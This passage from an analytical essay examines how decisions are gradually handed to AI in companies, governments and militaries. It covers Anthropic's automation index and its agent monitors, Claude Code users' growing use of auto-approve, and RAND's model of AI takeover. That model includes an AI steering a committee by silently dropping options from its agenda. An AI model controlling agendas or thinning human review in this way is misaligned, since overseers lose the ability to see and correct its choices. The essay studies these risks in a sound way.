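The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar, real case. In the 1950s the railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway company stopped the service in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had mostly avoided it. In a 1966 essay Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions". He argued that the separate choices of a hundred consumers in a market may produce a combined result that the same hundred would have voted against. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes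 his conclusion that consumers can suffer because each of their choices settles such a narrow question.

Each traveller who took the bus in June gained a little comfort, but the whole town suffered when it had no train in January. The town's dismay doesn't prove that it would have paid enough to keep the line, since people can regret losing something they wouldn't have paid for. Ticket sales couldn't show whether it would have, because nobody bought a ticket for the assurance that a train would be there. The same problem applies to trained clerks. A city may want them badly in the week the software fails, but no single application for housing benefit justifies their salaries.

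### Steps that weaken the power to refuse

Unlike a traveller's choice to take the bus in Ithaca, each concession in Awadh strengthened the other party, the East India Company. A ruler who dismissed his own soldiers to pay for the Company's was less able to refuse its next demand. The political scientist James Fearon (1996) built a mathematical model of such bargains in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*.

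Two states, a challenger and a defender, divide a territory. In each round the challenger announces a new division, and the defender either accepts it or fights. Both lose something in a war, and the winner keeps the whole territory permanently. Each state's chance of winning depends on the share it held in the previous round. Fearon also assumes that both sides know these rules and odds, that neither enjoys taking risks, that they can divide the territory as finely as they like, and that a small change in territory makes only a small change in the odds. The challenger cannot commit to stop announcing new divisions.

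Suppose the whole territory yields an income of 1 a year, and both states value next year's income at 90% of this year's, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. A war would cost the defender 2. Each state starts with half the territory, and its chance of winning a war equals its share.

- If the defender fights now, it can expect half of 10 minus the cost of 2, which is 3.
- If the challenger demands 2% of the territory and the defender gives way, the defender has an income of 0.48 this year. It can still fight next year with a 48% chance of winning, and that option is worth 2.52 today. The total is again 3, so it has no reason to fight.
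- If the challenger demands 3%, giving way is worth only 2.90, and the defender fights.

The challenger therefore takes 2%. The same comparison holds the next year, so the challenger takes another 2%. (In general, the slice equals the defender's cost of war times the square of one minus the discount factor, here 2 × 0.1².) After ten years the defender holds 30%. Fearon writes that the defender eventually prefers to "go out of business" quietly rather than fight a war it would almost surely lose.

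The defender foresees the whole sequence but gives way because a war would hurt it more than losing any one slice, and because it places little value today on income in the distant future. Keeping half the territory forever would be worth 5 to it, but the challenger can't credibly promise that. If land didn't affect military strength, the challenger would take 20% at once and stop there. Since it does, the defender resists large demands more firmly, so it loses territory more slowly but loses more in the end.

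Some sequences stop by themselves. Suppose the defender's strength falls only half as fast as its territory, so that with 10% of the land it would still win 30% of wars. Fighting is then worth 1 (30% of 10, minus 2), the same as keeping 10% forever, so the challenger can take no more. Fearon calls this "defense dominance". Under "offense dominance", strength shifts faster than territory, and a state that starts with a large enough lead gradually absorbs all or nearly all of the other.

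For a city, the equivalent question is whether its ability to leave its vendor falls faster or slower than the number of decisions it makes itself. A city that delegates only 30% of its cases but lets the vendor hold the only usable copy of the records may have to accept a bad contract at renewal, while a city that delegates 90% may be able to reject one if it has kept its own records and a working team.

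The results change when a small concession suddenly makes the challenger much more powerful. Fearon's examples include the far bank of a river and high ground such as the Golan Heights. The defender may fight over land it would otherwise give away, because it expects extortion or elimination afterwards. Both sides would do better if the challenger took the land and demanded nothing more, but it can't credibly promise to do so. War also requires power to be somewhat out of balance already, so that one state would rather fight than accept the existing division. Powell (2006) found the same commitment problem behind preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks.

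The model therefore predicts more open resistance to an abrupt transfer of power than to a gradual one, even when both would end equally badly. This fits the common intuition that a law giving a vendor every decision about benefits at once would meet more opposition than three years of small changes. But Fearon modeled two states under threat of war, and he did not test the model on delegation. He did think the same problem arises when firms divide a market or parties negotiate over electoral rules, and a city and its vendor are closer to those cases than to two states under threat of war.

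Fearon compares the defender's gradual losses to "salami tactics". *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have made his rivals abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In the chapter "The Art of Commitment", he points out that many territories are not worth a war. An intruder can therefore begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" (quoted in Maass, 2021) and continue in imperceptible steps.

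In Schelling's best-known illustration, which Athenarium also quotes, a parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, tells a similar story in which the Soviets send a division to calm some border clashes near West Berlin, then close the road to the city, then let the East Germans offer to feed the city. At each point the Western governments have to ask whether this is an invasion yet.

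Unlike Fearon's defender, the parent and the Western governments are enforcing a rule whose limit is vague. A clearer rule would help them. "A clerk reads every refusal before it goes out" is easier to defend than "people stay in charge", since everyone can see when the office breaks it. A clear line might even help a party that understands its position perfectly. Fearon finds that if territory can change hands only in lumps, a state that cares enough about the future will refuse to give up even the smallest one. The division of territory then stays fixed unless the other state prefers war.

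Maass also writes that governments find salami tactics attractive under several conditions, including when retaliation would be damaging, when reversal is unlikely, and when they can ease the other side's fears of further demands. An office that calls each new use of software a pilot scheme eases fears in much the same way, whether or not anyone there plans a next step.

### Competition

A company that refuses to delegate may go bankrupt, whereas a city that refuses only misses out on a saving. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems will come to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, and that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to those that give it up. They expect similar pressure on decision-makers at all levels, including in government, and conclude that those who resist it will "eventually be displaced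 by those who do not".

In their account, several things add to the pressure. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a person needs years of training. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for their staff, but have few such duties for software. The pressure can also start before the software works well, because firms and students who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in learning it.

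Suppose two haulage companies employ people to plan their routes, and each spends 100 to deliver a load. One switches to AI planning, which cuts its cost to 90, and wins customers by charging 95. The other has to follow. Once both have switched, competition pushes the price down towards 90, so the savings go to customers and the first company loses the extra profit that persuaded it to switch. Neither company earns much more than before, but neither can return to human planners unless the other does too, because it would spend 100 to deliver a load that sells for about 90.

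This can happen even when the losses are not shared. A company might know that it alone would bear the losses from a serious failure of the software in ten years, and still switch because it would otherwise be bankrupt in two.

The argument fails where human judgment adds more value than it costs. Suppose a reviewer costs 5 per decision and catches one bad decision in every 200 she reviews, and each bad decision does 3,000 of damage. She prevents 15 of damage per decision, so a company that pays for its own mistakes earns more by keeping her, and a rival that dismisses its reviewers falls behind. But the software may improve until she catches only one bad decision in 1,000, and she would then prevent 3 of damage per decision, which is less than she costs.

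Making a company pay for most of the harm it causes (high liability) can also keep people in charge. If the company in the example pays only a tenth of the damage and its customers bear the rest, the reviewer saves it 1.50 per decision, so it dismisses her, but it would keep her if it had to pay for everything. Full liability would also remove the problem of shared losses, because whoever takes a step would bear its whole expected cost. But liability favours whoever makes fewer mistakes, which could turn out to be the software. It also doesn't deter a company that could never pay the damages.

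Competition also puts less pressure on companies to replace people when a rule binds all of them. Airlines compete over very small differences in fares, but none saves money by flying a large passenger jet with one pilot, because regulators require two. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protections would last, because companies that profit from replacing people will use some of the profit to influence governments and public opinion. That danger is real, but the two-pilot rule has survived decades of pressure to cut costs.

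The claim about displacement is less convincing for governments than for companies, because states seldom disappear when a neighbour is more efficient. Rules that bind every state are harder to make, though, because no regulator stands above states and a government can't easily check whether a rival has let AI choose its military targets. The city's benefits office has no competitor at all, since an applicant can't take a claim to another city. It delegates because of its budget, and the council could pay to keep its clerks if it wanted to.

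### Would people organise against it?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that gradual scenarios portray people as too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating harms, describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, above all organised resistance. He points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

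Jedlička also doubts that the same process will continue to its end everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, and he expects them to diverge further. His "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, or even stop it before it arrives.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that corporate influence would get in the way. But they say little about strikes, political parties or revolts, and Jedlička is right that industrial history is full of these.

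His argument applies most directly to competition. The screenwriters' union reached a single agreement with the major studios that limited how they could use AI, so no studio that signed could undercut the others by ignoring the limits. Differences between countries are less reassuring than he suggests. If Europe requires human oversight and the United States doesn't, European companies must compete with companies that aren't bound by the rule, except where Europe can apply the rule to anything sold there.

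Resistance could also produce the binding agreement that the ten cities need. But if people can't see a threshold, they have nothing to protest against until they have crossed it, so to resist in time they would have to act on the expectation of harm. Jedlička thinks they might, and current protests against AI suggest that some people will, though he acknowledges that these protests are not yet large enough to stop AI from spreading.

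Jedlička has a much weaker answer to the problem of steps that reduce people's power to refuse later ones. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and each delegation to AI can reduce that need. He describes how early choices about a technology become hard to reverse. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry to form a political bloc that defends it, which would make each further step harder to oppose. He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. How much organised resistance can achieve therefore depends on whether it comes while people can still withhold something that others need.

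## Which economic, administrative and military decisions have been handed to AI?

How much people can still withhold depends on which decisions they have already handed to AI. By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the programming at some technology companies, helping officials choose which contracts to cancel, and steering armed drones over the last stretch to their targets. News reports tend to describe all three as AI "making decisions", which hides large differences in what people still do in each case.

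An AI system drafts when it produces text, a plan or code that a person can use or discard. It recommends when it proposes an outcome, such as refusing a claim, that takes effect only if a person agrees. It decides when the outcome takes effect unless a person intervenes. By this standard, the city's housing-benefit software started deciding once its recommendations took effect without a clerk's agreement. It may already have been deciding in practice if clerks rarely rejected its recommendations, but such cases are hard to identify because few organisations publish how often their staff do so.

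### AI research at Anthropic

The best-documented handover in the economy is at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". In September 2026 it published a figure for that share, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI.

The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person does. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution and put it into use by itself. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August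 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the starting point as 1% in March, which makes little difference.)

At AL4, the decisions handed to AI are mostly those within a task, such as how to structure a program or which fix to try first. A person still sets the task and can reject the result. The index measures a share of work rather than a share of decisions, so a researcher could hand over a quarter of her working week and still make every choice that determines what the next model will be like.

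Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led each piece of its work, based on internal records that included Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The index could rise without any change in who led the work if staff documented what their agents did more thoroughly, or if a newer model was readier to credit AI with leading. These effects probably don't explain the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the true figure is 26% or 15%.

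Surveying staff instead has not worked well. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed another staff survey, which Anthropic had cited in a report on the risks of its models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions badly.

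METR later spent 11 weeks between August and October doing its own research inside the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that human researchers remained in control, and that most of the speed-up came from them using AI as an assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Its main result was an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Because the estimate only measures speed, it can't confirm that Claude leads 26% of the work.

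Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the public has to trust METR's reading of documents it can't see. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

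Software also makes most of the decisions to block AI agents' actions at Anthropic. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. An automated monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion actions it checked that month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a person. Business Today reports that this system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, so people saw perhaps one in every one or two million through this review.

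The employee who set the task can also stop an agent or reject its work. That check is under strain too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has found that human code review now limits how fast it can work.

### How users of a coding agent loosen their supervision

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. If the user turns on auto-approve, the agent decides on each action instead of recommending it, though the user can still interrupt.

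Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The increase was gradual, with no single point at which users gave up control. Part of it may reflect people adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves. People who distrust the agent are also less likely to reach their 750th session, so the remaining users would look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

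Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong, which would mean that experienced users keep a good deal of effective control. But an interruption isn't always a refusal. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help.

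Users had some reason for their growing trust. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

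Anthropic sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. It found some sign of human involvement in 73% of them and judged only 0.8% irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where approving every step is less practical. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, far more than in any other field.

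These figures could understate or overstate human control. Claude classified the actions and could see only what passed through Anthropic's systems, so it would not have known if a person at the customer's end checked the agent's output later. But a person who appears to be involved may be approving everything, which would make human control weaker than the data suggest.

Use of such tools has since spread. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects with active coding agents on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, had more than doubled since late 2025. According to The Next Web, Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes there. These figures don't show who decided to accept the changes.

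### Other companies, and agents that buy, trade and hire

Surveys of businesses measure whether they use AI, but not which decisions they let it make. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. The US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of every size, found that the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The Census figure includes both firms where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot and firms that let an agent set their prices.

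Anthropic's data on its customers come a little closer to measuring delegated decisions. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 43% of uses were "automation", where the AI performs the task directly, and 57% were "augmentation", where it works with the person. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* later put automation at nearly eight in ten business interactions. Companies that build Claude into their own systems naturally automate more than people who type into a chat window, so the two figures don't show that automation nearly doubled. Automation also includes tasks other than making decisions. When an AI translates a contract without help, for example, somebody still chooses whether to sign it.

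In September 2025, Google published a protocol for payments by AI agents that lets shoppers either keep the decision to buy or delegate it. A shopper can approve a particular basket at a particular price, in which case the agent only recommends. Or the shopper can sign an instruction in advance, for example to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale for less than a set price, and the agent then decides when to pay. The protocol does not show how many shoppers delegate purchases this way.

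In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, dealt with suppliers and set the prices, while Andon's staff did the physical work and could have stopped Claude at any time. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. That autumn the research company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without anyone approving the trades. Four of them lost money. Customers have also connected Claude to trading systems, and Anthropic found a group of highly autonomous actions in which Claude placed cryptocurrency trades for profit, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real.

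Hiring affects many more people, and the dispute there is over whether software already makes the decisions. Derek Mobley, an American, sued the software company Workday for discrimination in 2023, saying he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through its recruitment software and got none of them. He says one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday told the court that employers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period covered by the case. It maintains that its customers make the hiring decisions. In May 2025 a judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim, without ruling on whether the software had discriminated. If an employer never opens the applications that the software ranks lowest, the software has decided those cases, but it is impossible to tell from the 1.1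 billion figure how often that happened.

### Government decisions

Governments let software decide against people well before current AI systems existed. The best-known case is Robodebt, which the Australian government launched nationally in 2016 to recover overpaid benefits. It used fixed rules and simple arithmetic, with no AI.

Benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held only a total for the year. Robodebt divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman had no work for half a year and claimed benefits, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her total was A$26,000, so the system counted A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported no income. It then calculated a debt for benefits she had been fully entitled to.

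Officials had used averaging before, but they usually investigated a discrepancy first and could ask the employer for records. Robodebt left that work to the recipient. Anyone who couldn't produce payslips, sometimes from years earlier, or who never saw the letter, could end up with a debt that no official had examined. The department had been starting about 20,000 such reviews a year, and at its peak the new scheme started that many in a week.

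People could still appeal, and some won. As early as 2017, members of the benefits appeal tribunal ruled that averaging alone didn't prove a debt. The department accepted the rulings in those cases but kept pursuing the other debts. In November 2019 it conceded a test case in the Federal Court and stopped relying on averaging alone, and in 2020 the government ended the scheme and promised refunds. The court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A settlement in 2020 added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before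 the scheme began.

Since 2025 two governments have announced that AI would take part in governing at the highest level. In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented Diella, an AI system with the image of a woman in traditional dress, as a minister in charge of public procurement. He promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. Diella had previously helped people obtain official documents as an assistant on a government website. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up the virtual minister, and the constitution requires ministers to be adult citizens. Reuters noted at the time that the government had given no details of any human oversight or of how it would stop people from manipulating the system. Diella's documented work is therefore issuing paperwork. Awarding contracts would be a much larger delegation, and the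 announcement isn't evidence that Diella has done so.

The United Arab Emirates set up an office in April 2025 to use AI in making laws. According to the Financial Times, the government planned for AI to track how laws affect the population and the economy and to suggest changes, and expected to make laws 70% faster. Two months later, the government announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. In these roles AI drafts and recommends, while the country's rulers and ministers still approve the laws. The government doesn't publish which proposals came from AI or how many the ministers turned down, so it is hard to check how much the system contributes.

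Canada's immigration department has delegated part of the decision to approve routine visitor visas to software. The software, partly derived by machine learning from past decisions, sorts the applications. According to the department's own published assessment, it can find a routine applicant eligible without an officer reviewing that question, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer then checks for security and criminal concerns and makes the final decision. Officers assess all the more complicated applications themselves.

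In January 2026 the US government began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments under Medicare, the public insurance for older people, are medically necessary. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment and can overrule the software, but the clinician works for a company that receives a share of the money saved by refusals.

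Officials have sometimes acted on poor recommendations from AI. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained code that a DOGE employee wrote in 2025 to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The AI model read only the first few pages of each contract, and it valued some at $34 million when they were worth about $35,000. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as suitable for cancellation, and ProPublica found that the department had ended at least two dozen of them. The department said that its staff had reviewed every contract before cancelling it.

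AI is used more widely to draft decisions than to recommend them, probably because drafting looks harmless. Nevada hired Google in 2024 to build a system that reads the transcripts of unemployment benefit appeals and writes a proposed ruling for a human referee. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write the first version of new safety regulations, and had already used it on an aviation rule. Officials still sign these documents, but writing the first version involves choosing which facts to mention and which options to leave out, so a referee who only corrects a draft may decide less of the case than it appears.

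Some governments have abandoned such systems. Amsterdam spent years building a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and took unusual care to make it fair. In a 2023 pilot, the model did no better than caseworkers and showed new biases, so the city dropped it, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw reported in 2025. The city could drop it easily because caseworkers had never stopped screening applications themselves.

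European law reserves some of these decisions for people. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for consent, contracts and specific laws. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling, like the definition of delegation, depends on what settles the matter in practice. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since allowed solely automated decisions in many more situations, provided that people can contest them and get a human review.

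### Targets, plans and weapons

US policy allows autonomous weapons to attack without a person approving each attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and a commander might meet the requirement by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

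A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts some kinds, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The directive therefore reserves for officials the decision to build and field such weapons, but doesn't settle whether a person or the weapon selects each target.

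In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy ordering the armed forces to adopt AI much faster, including agents for planning campaigns and managing battles. He also told officials to require AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their products. Anthropic refused to accept this for fully autonomous weapons. The strategy did not change the directive, and the contract terms that OpenAI published at the end of February still cited the 2023 text.

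In military targeting, AI mostly makes recommendations. The main American system, Maven, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, marks possible targets on a map and helps officers match them with weapons. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, reported in 2024 that an army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people to match the work of a targeting cell that had some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If that is right, most of the people who used to find and check targets are gone, though a person still approves each strike. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that Maven with Claude built into it had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and ranked them by importance. The American commander in the region said that people always made the final decision on what to shoot.

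Israel's army has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The magazine +972 reported in 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that officers often approved the results with very little checking. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

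Delegation of military planning is at an earlier stage. In 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build agents for its commands in Europe and the Pacific. The agents draft operational plans and test them in simulated battles. Commanders choose among the plans or write their own.

Ukrainian units have handed control of the final approach of some small attack drones to software, because jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link in the last few hundred metres. The pilot chooses a target, and a guidance module locks on to it and flies the drone the rest of the way without a signal. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that this raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. After the lock, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack, because the jamming also blocks a command to stop.

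A few military systems make more of the decisions themselves. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred operations. A person assigns the target, and the drones decide among themselves which will strike and when. In 2023 another Ukrainian developer told New Scientist that its drones had found and attacked Russian vehicles on a small scale without a human operator. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and the developer had an interest in making the claim.

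Weapons that select and fire at targets are much older than modern AI. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has installed on its ships since 1980, can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire without a separate order for each shot. A sailor turns the automatic mode on and can turn it off. Navies accepted this because a missile gives the crew only seconds to react and because few other objects approach a ship in the same way. Neither condition is there to protect bystanders when a system looks for soldiers in a town.

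States have agreed on few limits on military AI. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the UN Secretary-General has called for one by 2026. The clearest limit came in November 2024, when the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

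| Domain | Furthest documented step | Decision still reserved to people | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Agents complete most of a task from a high-level prompt in 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Which research to do, and whether to accept the result and release a model | Detailed, but the company rated itself with its own models. METR checked the speed of progress, and Anthropic redacted much of its evidence. Surveys of other firms measure use, not decisions |
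| Administration | Canadian software finds routine visa applicants eligible without an officer's review | Refusing a visa or a Medicare payment, and passing laws | Fairly good where agencies publish assessments or journalists obtain documents. Poor for Albania and the United Arab Emirates |
| Military | Drones in Ukraine fly the last stretch to a target that a pilot chose, and some divide the attack among themselves | Fielding a new autonomous weapon and using nuclear weapons. US policy does not reserve the choice of each target | Weak. Most of it comes from officials, manufacturers and unnamed sources |

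## When a person still approves, who decides?

After 1765 the Nawab of Bengal kept his title while the East India Company controlled the money and the soldiers. An official can likewise keep giving formal approval while software makes the decisions. In the Medicare trial a clinician signs every refusal, and American officers approve the strikes that Maven suggests. If these clinicians and officers approve whatever the software recommends, the software is already deciding, as in the benefits office.

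A rulebook shows who must approve a decision, but finding out whether their approval is a meaningful check requires watching what reviewers do when a recommendation is wrong.

### Counting whose agreement matters

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research institute, propose a way to measure how much of a collective decision still belongs to people. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to settle the choice. In a five-member committee that votes by majority, any group of three or more is decisive, but only groups of three are minimal.

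Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking three things over the years: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members a minimal coalition needs, and whether those members are people or AI systems. The table below uses a hypothetical five-seat committee in which an AI system takes over one seat at a time.

| Members | Minimal coalitions | People only | Two people and one AI | One person and two AI | AI only |
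|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four people, one AI | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Each replacement takes one seat from people, but the number of all-human coalitions falls from ten to four and then to one. Most of that drop comes with the first replacement, after which people still hold four of the five seats. With two AI members, the three people can still win if they all agree, but one person can also win by siding with both AI members. After the third replacement, the AI members can decide alone.

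Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. They call it human disenfranchisement when people lose their places without any AI system gaining one. If the council abolishes two of its five seats, any two of the remaining three members can settle a matter that used to take three. Every minimal coalition is still human, so a monitor who looked only at composition would report no change.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux describes this as a world where AI systems are in control and would have to choose to hand power back. But a committee under a human dictator also meets the formal condition, as does a five-member committee in which every member has a veto, since its only minimal coalition is the whole committee. Anyone using the condition to detect AI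 control would have to check who belongs to the coalition.

### Changing the result without changing a vote

Moon and Boudreaux's remaining route is agenda control, in which AI has no vote but selects the options that people see. Suppose a five-person committee has to close a gap in the benefits office's budget. It can draw on the city's reserves and keep the clerks, buy more software, or shorten the opening hours. Three members prefer to keep the clerks, with software second and shorter hours last. The other two prefer software, then shorter hours, then keeping the clerks. If the committee sees all three options, it votes three to two to keep the clerks.

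Now suppose an AI system prepares the papers and drops the clerks from the shortlist because it scores them as too expensive. The committee then chooses software over shorter hours by five votes to none, and the minutes record a unanimous decision. The members and their preferences are the same as before, and all ten minimal coalitions still consist entirely of humans. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest of the three routes because people can't notice the absence of an option they never knew about.

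The order of the votes can change the result even if the system leaves nothing out. Suppose two members of a five-member committee rank three plans A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and the fifth ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the committee votes on two plans and puts the winner against the third, and everyone votes for the plan they prefer each time, the plan that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

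*Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2002) models a related effect in a legislature whose members take turns making proposals. Members vote on each proposal as soon as it is made, and one that passes replaces whatever passed before. For some policies that involve strong conflict over who gets what, the last proposer is effectively a dictator, especially if enough members have had a chance to propose. This suggests that letting a committee add its own options may not protect it from an AI system that always drafts the final version.

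Coalition counts treat the members as separate, but two AI members that run on the same model may always vote alike. If they do, the pair wins whenever at least one of the three people joins it. With the people voting by coin toss, the pair would win seven times out of eight, while a member of a committee of five independent coin-tossers is on the winning side eleven times out of sixteen. The counts also don't measure whether the decisions are getting better or worse, or whether an AI member favours the vendor that trained it.

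If the decider is defined as the decisive coalition, meaning a group that can settle the outcome on its own, the largest omission is whether its members pay attention. A visa officer who can overrule the software counts as an entirely human decisive coalition of one, whether or not she reads the file.

### What people do with wrong advice

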